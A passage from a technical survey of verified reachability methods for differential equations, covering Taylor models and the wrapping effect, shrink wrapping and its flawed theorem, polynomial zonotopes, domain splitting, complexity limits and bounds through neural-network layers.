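e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]

cos x = 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010]

The program multiplies the polynomials symbolically. The two x² terms cancel exactly, leaving 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4. The program keeps the terms up to degree 2, here 1 + x, and moves everything else into the new remainder.

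| Contribution to the remainder | Interval |
|---|---|
| Dropped term −x³/2 | −0.167 to 0.167 |
| Dropped term −x⁴/4 | −0.058 to 0 |
| Polynomial for e^x times remainder of cos x | 0 to 0.0194 |
| Polynomial for cos x times remainder of e^x | −0.112 to 0.112 |
| Remainder times remainder | −0.0012 to 0.0012 |
| Total, rounded outwards | −0.339 to 0.300 |

The product is therefore 1 + x + [−0.339, 0.300]. (Neher and colleagues print [−0.295, 0.485] because of slips in the arithmetic. Both intervals contain the true difference between e^x·cos x and 1 + x, which runs from −0.155 to 0.078.)

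On a box this wide, the Taylor model gives a range of −0.032 to 1.993, which is looser than the 0.385 to 2 obtained by multiplying the ranges of the two factors directly. The Taylor model's advantage appears on narrower boxes. Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, state a theorem that a degree-d model's remainder stays proportional to the (d + 1)-th power of the box width through sums, products and standard functions. With degree 2, a box ten times narrower has a remainder about a thousand times smaller.

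A program can also insert one Taylor model into another, but only if the outer model is valid over the whole range of the inner one. In an example from Neher and colleagues, the model for e^x holds only for inputs up to 0.693, but cos 0 is 1. Inserting the model for cos x into it gives a value between 2.339 and 2.662 at x = 0, while the true value is e, or about 2.718.

### One integration step

To solve a differential equation, the program needs a Taylor model of the solution over a short time step. Neher and colleagues use the example

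u′ = v, v′ = u²

where u starts between 0.95 and 1.05 and v between −1.05 and −0.95. They write the starting values as u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, with a and b between −0.05 and 0.05, and choose degree 3 and a step of 0.1.

The polynomial comes from Picard iteration, which rewrites the equations as integrals:

u(τ) = u(0) + ∫ v, v(τ) = v(0) + ∫ u²

Here τ is the time since the start of the step, and the integrals run from 0 to τ. The program inserts a guess on the right and gets a better guess on the left. If it starts with the constants 1 + a and −1 + b, the first round gives

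u = 1 + a − τ + bτ

v = −1 + b + τ + 2aτ + a²τ

After two more rounds, without the terms above degree 3, the polynomial for u is

1 + a − τ + bτ + τ²/2 + aτ² − τ³/3

The program still has to bound the error of these polynomials. It guesses a remainder interval for each variable, adds it to the polynomial and inserts the result into the integrals. Suppose that, for all allowed a, b and τ, the output lies inside the same polynomials plus the same remainders. Then a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too. If the output does not fit, the program can enlarge the remainders and try again, as *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes, or shorten the step. At τ = 0.1 the result is

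u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079]

v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a² + [−0.000176, 0.000161]

The term 0.1a² bends the set slightly. These expressions describe the starting set for the next step, and over later steps the polynomials can represent the set as it curves and twists.

### Why the remainder still wraps

The polynomials preserve each variable's dependence on a and b, so this part of the set does not wrap. The remainder, however, is a box, so a linear step with matrix A multiplies its widths by |A|, as with the boxes in Moore's rotating square. In the example above, the remainder of u is 0.00013 wide after one step and 0.00028 after two.

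A higher polynomial degree makes the errors added at each step smaller but does not stop them from growing. Neumaier points out that rounding errors alone can start this growth, and that in most problems they soon make the bounds meaningless. Once the remainders are large, they also multiply the polynomials in every nonlinear operation. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) notes that Taylor-model arithmetic then degenerates into interval analysis and the error accumulates rapidly.

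### Shrink wrapping

Berz and Makino's first remedy was shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial until it covers the remainder and then sets the remainder to zero. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, uses a one-variable example to show why a larger polynomial can give a tighter result. Suppose the state is x + [−0.1, 0.1], with x between −1 and 1. Squaring it gives x² + [−0.21, 0.21], which ranges from −0.21 to 1.21 although no square is negative. Shrink wrapping first replaces the state with 1.1·x, which covers the same range from −1.1 to 1.1. Its square is 1.21·x², which ranges from 0 to 1.21.

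With several variables, the program subtracts the constant terms and multiplies by the inverse of the polynomial's linear part. This turns the polynomial into x + S(x), where S contains the nonlinear terms. Let s be a bound on the size of S, t a bound on its partial derivatives and r a bound on the remainder, for inputs between −1 and 1. Makino and Berz multiply the whole polynomial by the factor

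σ = 1 + r/((1 − (n − 1)·t)·(1 − s))

In their integrations of an asteroid's orbit, r was typically 10⁻⁷ and s and t were 10⁻⁴, so the polynomial grew by about one part in ten million each time.

For linear systems, shrink wrapping amounts to the parallelepiped method, so it too fails when the eigenvalues differ in size.

### Preconditioning

Berz and Makino's second remedy, preconditioning, does for Taylor models what Lohner's QR method does for parallelepipeds. The program stores the set as two Taylor models, one inserted into the other. The outer model describes a convenient shape, such as a rotated box, and the inner model describes how positions within that shape depend on the original starting values.

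The program needs to integrate only the outer model, because the inner one does not involve time. It then chooses new perpendicular axes from a QR factorisation of the outer model's linear part. It keeps only these axes and the centre in the outer model and moves all the curvature and the remainder into the inner one. It must also rescale the two models so that the inner one's range stays inside the box on which the outer one is valid. For linear systems, the remainder then grows as it does in Lohner's method.

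The extra operations in preconditioning widen the remainder at first. In the example with u′ = v and v′ = u², the remainder of u after two steps is 0.00076 wide with preconditioning and 0.00028 without it. Neher and colleagues found that the advantage of preconditioning appears only after several steps.

Makino and Berz also use curvilinear coordinates as an alternative to axes from a QR factorisation. One axis points along the direction of motion. For a body orbiting the sun, the second points roughly towards the sun and the third is perpendicular to both. Neher and colleagues describe the best choice of axes as an open question.

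### Six methods on three linear systems

Neher and colleagues tested these remedies on three linear systems with three variables each. The first system contracts along two directions and leaves the other unchanged (its eigenvalues are −1/2, −3/4 and 0). The second only rotates (±i and 0), and the third rotates and contracts (±i and −1/2). Each variable started between 0.999 and 1.001, and the aim was to reach t = 100. Lohner's program AWA ran the three older methods, and COSY ran the Taylor models with degree 12.

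| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes with fixed axes | succeeds | stops at t = 76.5 | stops at t = 85.5 |
| Parallelepiped method | stops at t = 52.6 | succeeds | stops at t = 75.2 |
| Lohner's QR method | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Taylor model, unprotected | ±4·10²² | ±8·10³⁶ | ±9·10⁴³ |
| Taylor model, shrink wrapping | ±2·10¹¹¹ | succeeds | ±2·10¹⁰⁷ |
| Taylor model, QR preconditioning | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

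In the successful runs, the final interval for the first variable was 0.002 to 0.003 wide. The other entries in the lower half of the table are bounds on the same variable, whose true value is below 2.

Fixed boxes succeeded on the contraction because reversing the sign of the third variable removes every minus sign from the step matrix. Neher and colleagues had expected the unprotected Taylor model to succeed there too and could not explain why it failed. One likely cause is that the remainder check, like Moore's first method, adds the change over the step to the old remainder as a separate term. For a system x′ = B·x, the remainder then grows at a rate of ρ(|B|) per unit of time, even if the system is damped. This rate is 0.82 for the contraction, 1.14 for the rotation and 1.3 for the system that does both. At these rates, an initial error of 10⁻¹³ would reach roughly 10²², 10³⁷ and 10⁴⁴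 at t = 100, close to the bounds in the table.

For linear systems, the best Taylor method only matched Lohner's. It needed fewer steps on the contraction, 122 compared with 216, but about eight times as many on the rotation. Neher and colleagues attribute part of that difference to their own choice of settings in COSY.

### Curved sets and an asteroid

Taylor models do better on nonlinear problems with large starting sets. On the example with u′ = v and v′ = u², AWA and COSY both used degree 18 and QR factorisation. Their enclosures were similar at first, but AWA's began to grow rapidly shortly before t = 2.8. AWA stopped at t = 3.75, while COSY continued to t = 6. Neher and colleagues attribute the difference to COSY's ability to use curved sets.

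The same thing happens with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which model predator and prey populations that rise and fall in cycles. When each population was uncertain by ±0.05, AWA could not complete a single cycle. According to Bünger, COSY completed it in seven seconds, with enclosures 0.42 wide for the prey and 0.11 for the predators.

The best-known application is the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11, which passes close to the Earth. Its state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. Berz, Makino and Jens Hoefkens wanted to rule out a collision for every starting state compatible with the observations. Neumaier reports that their program handled ten years of a complicated model of the solar system with only moderate wrapping. In Hoefkens's comparison, AWA handled only one year of a much simpler problem with the sun alone. Berz and Makino report in *Validated Integration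 of Asteroid Orbits* that the full model includes relativistic corrections and that their method keeps overestimation to a few percent for up to 100 years.

Bünger compares verifyode, Bünger's own program, with several others on the version with the sun alone. The results for the others come from a dissertation by Ingo Eble, who wrote the program RIOT. The starting position was known to within about 7 kilometres in each direction. Widths are in units of the distance from the Earth to the sun.

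| Program | Width after 2.75 years | Width after 5.5 years | Seconds for 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | 4.6·10⁻⁵ | 8.9·10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| COSY, shrink wrapping only | 1.9·10⁻⁴ | failed | – |
| COSY, QR preconditioning and blunting | 4.9·10⁻⁵ | 1.5·10⁻⁴ | 3,427 |
| RIOT | 4.1·10⁻⁵ | 8.6·10⁻³ | 111,640 |
| verifyode | 4.3·10⁻⁵ | 1.2·10⁻⁴ | 7,467 |

After 2.75 years, AWA's enclosure was about as good as the best Taylor models, and AWA was hundreds of times faster. The Taylor models pulled ahead later. AWA broke down after 7.44 years, while COSY with preconditioning reached 23 years, or about 13 orbits, without difficulty. (Bünger ran verifyode on a faster computer, so its time is not directly comparable.)

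The comparison also depends on tuning. When Makino optimised the settings and formulas for both programs, AWA completed about three orbits, or roughly five years. COSY's overestimation per orbit was then about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, but COSY used 60 times as much computation.

### The dispute over wrapping

In 2001, Berz claimed that Taylor models had led to a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect". A year later, Neumaier called the claim unfounded because it rested on no theory and very few examples. He accepted that Taylor models can drastically reduce the wrapping that comes from curved sets, but objected that they do nothing about the wrapping that comes from the remainder, which occurs even in linear systems.

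Neumaier also doubted that shrink wrapping could fill the gap. He expected it to work on the asteroid, whose motion is stable, but to fail on systems that preserve volume and are locally unstable. Even a simple two-variable system can have both properties. He added that the published algorithm described only one time step. Without knowing how the program passed the set from one step to the next, nobody could check that its results were rigorous. Berz supplied much of the missing detail in lectures in 2002.

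Preconditioning answered the objection about shrink wrapping, and the linear tests support both sides. Taylor models without protection were useless in all three tests, as Neumaier had argued, but succeeded in all three with preconditioning. But the protection came from the same QR factorisation that Lohner had used. There is still little theory for nonlinear systems. Bünger wrote in 2017 that no complete error analysis explained why shrink wrapping worked as well as it did. More recently, Iraky and Sogokon (2026), in *TERA*, a new software framework for Taylor models, say that Taylor models mitigate the wrapping effect, which is a weaker claim than Berz's.

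Bünger also found that the theorem behind shrink wrapping is false. According to the theorem, multiplying the polynomial by σ produces a set that covers the old set and its remainder. Makino and Berz assumed in their proof that scaling a set up moves its border outwards along every axis, which is true of a box around the origin but not of every curved set.

One of Bünger's counterexamples has two variables. The polynomial is

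(x₁, x₂ + 0.1·(x₁² − x₂²))

with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and a remainder of ±0.005. The theorem's factor is σ = 1.0069. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the polynomial gives the point (1, 1), so with the remainder the original set includes (0.995, 1.005). To reach that point with the enlarged polynomial, x₂ would have to be about 1.0005, which is outside the allowed range. The enlarged set misses only a tiny sliver near one corner, but a verified method must not miss any reachable state. Such counterexamples exist however small the remainder and the nonlinear terms are.

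Bünger's correction stretches the inputs instead of the output. If r bounds the remainder and t bounds the partial derivatives of the nonlinear part, the program lets each input range from −σ to σ, where

σ = 1 + r/(1 − n·t)

The bound t must now hold on the stretched domain, whose size depends on σ. The program therefore estimates σ by iteration and then verifies it. For the counterexample, σ = 1.0084 is enough.

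Both COSY and RIOT used the original theorem, so their enclosures with shrink wrapping, including those for the asteroid, were not strictly proved. The errors were probably harmless in practice. With the corrected theorem, verifyode obtained an even narrower enclosure than COSY after 5.5 simulated years. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) added preconditioning to verifyode and published the code.

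The error went unreported for more than a decade, even though the method is meant to be rigorous. One safeguard is to have an independent program check each result. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) proposes a format for this that stores, for each time step, a preconditioned Taylor model and the data needed to confirm the remainder check. The paper shows that an established formal logic for differential equations can prove any enclosure that passes. A user would then have to trust the proof checker but not the program that found the enclosure.

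### The number of coefficients

All these nonlinear examples have between two and six variables, because Taylor models become expensive in higher dimensions. A complete polynomial of degree d in n starting values has

(n + d)!/(n!·d!)

coefficients, and each state variable needs its own polynomial.

| Starting values n | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 28 | 84 | 8,008 |
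| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4.7·10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 | 2.9·10²³ |

With 1,000 variables and degree 3, the whole state takes about 168 billion coefficients, or 1.3 terabytes. The asteroid runs used degree 10, which would take too much memory even for 100 variables. For a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows polynomially in n. Lowering the degree saves memory but moves more of the dynamics into the remainder, where wrapping enlarges the error.

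The polynomials need fewer coefficients if only a few starting values are uncertain. A system with 1,000 state variables but three uncertain starting values needs 20 coefficients per state variable at degree 3. Sparse systems also need far less storage. However, a disturbance that can change at every step would add new variables to the polynomials each time. If the program puts the disturbance into the remainder instead, it is subject to the wrapping effect.

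A safety check also needs the range of the final polynomial, and simple interval evaluation brings back the dependency problem. Neumaier's method finds the exact range of a quadratic polynomial on a box, but for n variables it may have to solve up to 3ⁿ linear systems, because each variable can be at its lower bound, upper bound or in between. For 100 variables, that is about 5·10⁴⁷ systems. Hoefkens, Berz and Makino had described Taylor models as a cure for the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth of work with the number of variables. Neumaier replied that, in early tests on optimisation problems, they seemed to delay it very little.

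### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes, which Matthias Althoff introduced in 2013, avoid storing a complete polynomial. In the sparse form now in use, which Niklas Kochdumper and Althoff published in 2021, the program keeps a list of terms and records which powers of which variables occur in each. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the example

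α₁·(2, 1) + α₂·(0, 2) + α₁α₂³·(1, 1) + β·(1, 0.5)

where α₁, α₂ and β lie between −1 and 1. The term α₁α₂³ makes the set curved. A complete polynomial of degree 4 in α₁ and α₂ would have 15 terms, but this one stores three.

The last term is an ordinary generator with its own factor β, which appears nowhere else. Such independent generators serve the same purpose as a Taylor model's remainder. They form a zonotope rather than a box, so they cause no wrapping error until the program has to reduce their number.

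The factors α carry labels that identify when two sets depend on the same uncertainty. For example, a program might compute A·x + x for every point x in the square whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1, where A rotates x by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2. If the program treats the two occurrences of x as independent, the dependency problem arises for sets as it does for numbers, and the computed set has an area of 28 instead of 20.

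Nonlinear steps add terms. Squaring a polynomial with 100 terms can produce 5,050 different products, and squaring the result can produce more than 12 million. The program therefore has to replace the least important terms with independent generators, which straightens part of the set and adds over-approximation error. The user can choose how many terms to keep, whereas in a complete Taylor model the degree and the number of variables determine the count.

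Huang and colleagues apply polynomial zonotopes to linear systems with uncertain parameters, such as a car that turns at a constant but unknown rate. The equations are linear for any given rate, but the positions the car can reach at a given time form a curved set because each rate bends the car's path differently. Earlier methods enclosed this set in a convex one. Their polynomial zonotopes gave tighter enclosures than other current methods on two benchmarks, one of them a platoon of vehicles with nine state variables.

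Their sets are described by polynomials in which no variable appears with a power above 1. Such a polynomial is a straight line in any one variable when the others are fixed, so its largest and smallest values over a box are always reached at corners. A program can therefore ignore the box's interior when it checks whether the set touches an unsafe region. The number of corners doubles with each added variable, and Huang and colleagues developed an algorithm to search them more efficiently.

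Other recent work changes the form of the terms. Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025), in *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, add variables that can take only two values, so one description can cover several separate curved pieces. Such pieces arise when a system switches between modes, for example when a thermostat turns a heater on in some possible states but not in others. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) combines polynomial zonotopes with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the approximation error more evenly over an interval than Taylor polynomials do. Neumaier had pointed to evidence that Chebyshev expansions could be orders of magnitude more accurate. When a multiplication produces powers too high to keep, a Taylor model replaces them with their whole range, while a Chebyshev expansion approximates them with lower powers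 and leaves a much smaller remainder.

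## Splitting: tighter bounds from exponentially many pieces

All the methods described so far give tighter bounds when they start from a smaller set. A program can therefore cut the starting set into pieces, compute an enclosure for each piece and combine the results. Every starting state lies in some piece, so the combined set still contains every reachable state.

For the logistic map with μ = 2 and a starting value between 0.45 and 0.55, one step of interval evaluation gave a range 0.2 wide, while the true range is 0.005 wide. The table shows how much of this excess remains when the program first cuts the starting interval into equal pieces.

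| Pieces | Computed range | Excess width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 to 0.605 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.486 to 0.510 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.4941 to 0.5010 | 0.0019 |

Using ten times as many pieces cuts the excess to a tenth. But each further step doubles the width of every piece, so keeping the same accuracy for one more step takes twice as many pieces.

Splitting also helps with curved sets, because small boxes can follow the arc of points (a, a²), which no zonotope can enclose tightly. In *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, Zhang (2026) needed 213 boxes to cover this arc when the boxes could extend up to 0.3 beyond it in each coordinate, 2,389 when the limit was 0.1, and 46,421 when it was 0.02. The count grew about as fast as it would to cover a two-dimensional area, although the arc is a curve.

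### Counting the pieces

Cutting each of n axes into m equal parts makes m^n pieces. Suppose the starting set has width w along each axis, and the method's excess grows by a factor of q per step. After K steps, the excess of one piece is about

(w/m)·q^K

To hold this at a fixed level, m must grow in proportion to q^K, so the number of pieces grows as

m^n ∝ q^(nK)

The exponent is the product of dimension and horizon, as it was for the volume of a wrapped box. For q = 1.1 and K = 50, q^K is about 117, so the program has to cut each axis into about that many parts to keep the final excess no larger than the starting width w.

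With a second-order method, halving a piece cuts its excess to a quarter, so m needs to grow only as q^(K/2) and the number of pieces as q^(nK/2). The table assumes that both kinds of method have the same excess without splitting.

| Variables n | Pieces, first-order method | Pieces, second-order method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13,781 | 117 |
| 6 | 2.6·10¹² | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 2.5·10⁴¹ | 5·10²⁰ |

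At a billion pieces per second, the first-order method would take 44 minutes for six variables and about 8·10²⁴ years for twenty. The second-order method would take about 16,000 years for twenty. It covers twice the horizon with a given number of pieces, but the number of pieces needed still grows exponentially.

Wrapping is a first-order error because the box around a tilted square is too wide by the same factor however small the square is. So a program that re-encloses its pieces in upright boxes does not get the second-order saving, even if it evaluates every formula exactly. Zhang tested this on Moore's rotating square with a tolerance of 0.02. When the program used upright boxes at each step, it needed more and more pieces as the square turned. With Lohner's moving axes, it needed 85 pieces at each of nine moments during a full turn.

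Splitting the starting set also does nothing about disturbances that enter later. A program can split the set of disturbances too, but then it has to follow every sequence of pieces. With just two pieces per step, 50 steps give about 10¹⁵ sequences.

### Cutting only where it helps

Uniform splitting wastes most of its pieces if only a few variables cause the excess. If two of twenty variables cause nearly all of it, cutting only those two takes 13,781 pieces in the first-order example instead of 2.5·10⁴¹. This works only if the uncut variables contribute little excess over the whole horizon. With q^K = 117, a variable that starts a hundredth as wide as the final tolerance can grow enough to use up the whole tolerance.

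In *Rigorous Reachability Analysis and Domain Decomposition of Taylor Models*, Berz and Makino (2017) choose which variable to split while the computation runs. When the remainder of a Taylor model exceeds a preset limit, their program cuts the starting box along the variable responsible for the set's longest axis. If it then fails to absorb the remainder into the polynomial, it cuts along the variable on which the error depends most. It continues with one half and stores the other for later.

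They tested this on the Duffing equation, which describes a damped oscillator under a periodic force and can behave chaotically. Both variables started between −2 and 2, and the program began with a grid of 12 by 12 boxes. By time π it had cut these 144 boxes into 343 pieces. The shortest side of any piece was a sixteenth of a starting box's side, and a uniform grid that fine would have had 36,864 pieces. The run took about 20 minutes at an accuracy of 10⁻⁵ and 100 minutes at 10⁻¹⁰.

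Taylor models also let a program split a set after the integration, by evaluating the polynomial on smaller starting boxes without solving the equation again. An interval method would have to repeat the integration for each smaller box.

Taylor models of a high degree d need far fewer pieces, because their error has order d + 1. In the example with twenty variables, degree 10 would reduce the number of pieces to about 5,800. But each piece needs twenty polynomials, and a complete polynomial of degree 10 in twenty variables has 30 million coefficients. Most of the computation added by high dimension now comes from the size of each piece rather than the number of pieces.

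Althoff, Stursberg and Buss apply the same idea to zonotopes in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (2008). If the linear approximation's error at some step exceeds a user-set limit, their program splits the current zonotope in two by halving one generator g. The halves are centred at c − g/2 and c + g/2, where c is the original centre, and both keep all the other generators. The program tries every generator and chooses the one whose halves have the smallest errors relative to the limit.

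The two halves overlap, and the overlap grows with the number of generators. In an extreme case with ten equal, parallel generators, halving one would leave each piece 95% as wide as the original. Althoff and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the zonotope's order before splitting it, although the reduction also adds some over-approximation.

Their program also deletes pieces that earlier sets already cover, which limited the number of pieces on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test with two variables. The computation took 76 seconds, and after one cycle the reachable set lay inside the starting set. They also tested a chain of water tanks, with one variable per tank. The time rose from 18 seconds for 6 tanks to 704 seconds for 30, roughly as n^2.3, where n is the number of tanks. A fixed grid with ten segments per axis would have had 10³⁰ regions for 30 tanks. But the water tanks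 are an easy case, because each level depends directly on only one or two others and the system is only mildly nonlinear. Althoff and colleagues warn that their program may get stuck on highly nonlinear systems, such as chaotic ones.

A program can also compute a rough enclosure for each piece and cut only the pieces whose enclosures touch the unsafe region. Suppose it has to prove that one step of the logistic map with μ = 2 takes every value between 0 and 1 to a value below 0.55. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. A program that keeps halving every piece succeeds with 32 pieces, while one that halves only the pieces that fail the check needs 12. If the limit is 0.505, the first program needs 256 pieces and the second needs 44.

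This strategy saves work only if most of the starting set leads to states far from danger. If every trajectory passes close to the unsafe region, nearly every piece fails the check and the program ends up with a uniform grid.

### The cluster effect

In the example with the limit of 0.505, 20 of the 44 pieces lie within 0.04 of x = 0.5. The map is nearly flat there, so many neighbouring pieces have almost the same maximum, and the program must split them all finely. This accumulation of small boxes near a stationary point is called the cluster effect. Baker Kearfott and Kaisheng Du analysed it for branch-and-bound methods, which search for a minimum or maximum by repeatedly splitting boxes and discarding those that cannot contain it.

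At a distance d from a smooth maximum, a function typically lies about a·d² below its highest value, where a measures how sharply it curves. Suppose the method's excess on a piece of width h is C·h^s, where s is its approximation order. If the limit is barely above the maximum, the method cannot clear a piece when a·d² is less than C·h^s, which means when

d < √(C/a)·h^(s/2)

Dividing this distance by h gives the number of uncleared pieces in each direction along an axis. This number is about √(C/a)·h^(s/2 − 1), and with n variables, the total grows as its n-th power.

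For a first-order method, the number of pieces along each axis grows as the pieces shrink. With h = 0.01 and C = a, there are 10 in each direction, or 20 per axis, which makes about 10¹³ pieces for ten variables. For a second-order method, the number per axis does not depend on h, but the total is still exponential in n. Four pieces per axis would make about a million pieces for ten variables and 10¹² for twenty. Third-order methods avoid the effect unless a is very small, which happens when the function is almost flat in some direction.

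Neumaier notes that the effect occurs near every local minimum whose value is close to or below the best found so far. In a safety proof, these minima correspond to the points where trajectories come closest to the unsafe region. A program can sometimes eliminate a whole cluster at once by using derivatives to show where the extreme value must lie, but this also fails when the function is almost flat.

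### Following only the boundary

The boundary of a set has one dimension fewer than the set itself. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, and cutting every face into m parts per axis gives

2n·m^(n−1)

pieces instead of m^n. This saves a factor of m/(2n). For m = 117, the factor is 29 with two variables, 10 with six and only 3 with twenty.

Boundary tracking requires the map from starting states to final states to be a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and one-to-one and has a continuous inverse. Such a map takes the boundary of the starting set to the boundary of the final set. Zhang proves that a differential equation produces a homeomorphism if its rates of change are locally Lipschitz, which rules out infinitely steep changes, and all its solutions exist up to the end time. Different trajectories of such an equation never meet. The proof uses a 1912 theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer.

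Systems that move in discrete steps may lack this property. For example, the logistic map with μ = 2 sends both ends of the interval [0.45, 0.55] to 0.495, but it sends the midpoint to 0.5. A program that followed only the ends would miss every value above 0.495.

The method can still work when there are disturbances. In *Over- and Under-Approximating Reach Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018), Xue, Wang and colleagues proved that every point on the boundary of the full reachable set comes from the boundary of the starting set, provided that the map is a homeomorphism for each possible disturbance. They considered disturbances that change at a limited rate, in delay equations of the same kind as the Mackey–Glass equation. Their proof that such equations meet the homeomorphism condition requires a short enough delay. It allowed delays of up to 2.5 time units in one example,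 and another example used a delay of 0.02.

### The 2026 cover algorithm

Zhang's algorithm, developed with Chee Yap, lets the user choose a tolerance ε in advance. It returns a collection of boxes that contains every state reachable at time T and extends at most ε beyond them in each coordinate. For each starting box, it tries to compute an enclosure narrower than ε. If it succeeds only for a smaller box around the midpoint, it halves the starting box along every axis and tries again on each of the 2^n pieces.

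The algorithm always finishes if every starting state has a unique solution up to time T. Earlier programs guaranteed that their results were correct but not that they would produce one. The guarantee applies to an ideal version with unlimited precision, while the present program uses ordinary machine precision. The number of starting boxes it may have to process is on the order of

(2·w·e^(μT)/ε)^n

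where w is the width of the starting box and μ here bounds the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The factor e^(μT) takes the place of q^K, but it comes from a bound on the system's own stretching, so better coordinates cannot remove it.

The boundary version applies the same procedure to each face of the starting box. On the Van der Pol oscillator with ε = 1, it needed at most 10 starting boxes and 0.31 seconds for times up to T = 2. At T = 4, it needed 56 boxes and 20.36 seconds. (These times come from the paper's text, but its results table gives 0.15 and 2.36 seconds.) The amount of computation depends heavily on the system. For u′ = v and v′ = u², the number of boxes rose only from 8 to 11 between T = 2 and T = 4.

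Zhang also compared the algorithm with CAPD and VNODE-LP, two established programs that use versions of Lohner's method. In a predator-prey model at T = 4, the smallest box around the new algorithm's cover was about an eighth as wide as theirs. At T = 5.5 both programs failed, while the new algorithm took 3.4 seconds with the full cover and 1.2 seconds with the boundary cover.

Following the boundary was faster than covering the whole set for most of the two-variable systems over longer time horizons, but it took three to six times as long for both three-variable systems. None of the tests had more than three variables.

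A boundary cover can also miss an unsafe region that lies entirely inside the boundary, so the program has to fill the interior with more boxes. This requires no more integration, but if ε is too large, the boundary cover may have several holes, and the program then has to work out which of them belong to the reachable set. Zhang describes this as difficult in higher dimensions.

### The hardness of bounding a range

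Complexity theory limits how far any method can avoid this exponential growth. Bounding the range of a function over a box is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

To see where the difficulty comes from, give each person in a group a variable between −1 and 1, and let f be the sum of

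(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4

over all pairs of friends i and j. The function is convex, so it has its maximum at a corner of the box, where every variable is −1 or 1. Each corner divides the people into two teams, and f counts the friendships between teams. The upper end of the range is therefore the largest number of friendships that any division can separate, and finding this number is a standard NP-hard problem.

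Shrinking the box so that each variable lies between −ε and ε does not make the problem easier. It multiplies every value of f by ε², so finding the maximum to within a small multiple of ε² is as hard as before. Neumaier cites a proof by Vladik Kreinovich that bounding the range to this second-order accuracy is NP-hard in general. Centred forms are fast and also have second-order error, C·ε², but the constant C depends on the function and can be large. The proof applies when the error must be within the same small multiple of ε² for every function.

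Kreinovich and Kosheleva proved in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard* that it is also NP-hard to guarantee a looser enclosure, one at most k times as wide as the true range, for any fixed k.

These results concern the hardest functions as the number of variables grows, so they do not show that any particular system is hard to verify. For example, if each variable can only raise the result or only lower it, two evaluations give the exact range. Interval computations are also almost always easy when the input intervals are small enough (Lakeyev and Kreinovich, 1995, *If Input Intervals Are Small Enough*). A program can make its intervals small by splitting them, but then it has to process many of them.

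NP-hardness also doesn't determine how fast the running time must grow. For that, researchers often rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in its number of variables. If 3-SAT problems can be rewritten as range-bounding problems without many more variables, the hypothesis implies that range bounding takes exponential time too.

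In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). Lower bounds that relied on it are no longer supported. But the improvement is small. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for n variables as roughly exp(n/√(log n)). For a million variables, √(log n) is about 3.7, so the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 270,000, ignoring constants.

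The NP-hardness results and the count of q^(nK) pieces still stand, because neither depended on the hypothesis. The count follows from how uniform splitting works, so it does not rule out a faster method that does not use splitting.

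## Neural networks in the loop: learned controllers and learned dynamics

In many newer systems a neural network chooses the control action, and sometimes another network replaces the equations of motion. A reachability program must then propagate sets through the networks too. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that exact verification is NP-complete even for a single network on its own. Programs therefore compute enclosures, and much of the over-approximation error again comes from dependency and wrapping.

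### How a set passes through a layer

A layer of a network takes a list of numbers x, computes

v = W·x + b

with a fixed matrix W and a fixed list b, and then applies an activation function to each entry of v. The most common activation function is ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The affine part, W·x + b, is an ordinary linear step. A zonotope passes through it exactly, while the widths of a box are multiplied by |W|.

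The ReLU causes no excess if the range of v lies entirely on one side of zero, because it then either changes nothing or returns zero. If the range runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the function has a kink inside the range. Interval arithmetic encloses the output between 0 and u and forgets how it depends on v. Linear bounds keep part of that dependence:

α·v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u·(v − l)/(u − l)

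The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the program can choose any slope α between 0 and 1 for the lower bound.

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. The true maximum of y is 2. The bound of 4 is too high because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. The linear upper bounds on h₁ and h₂ are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

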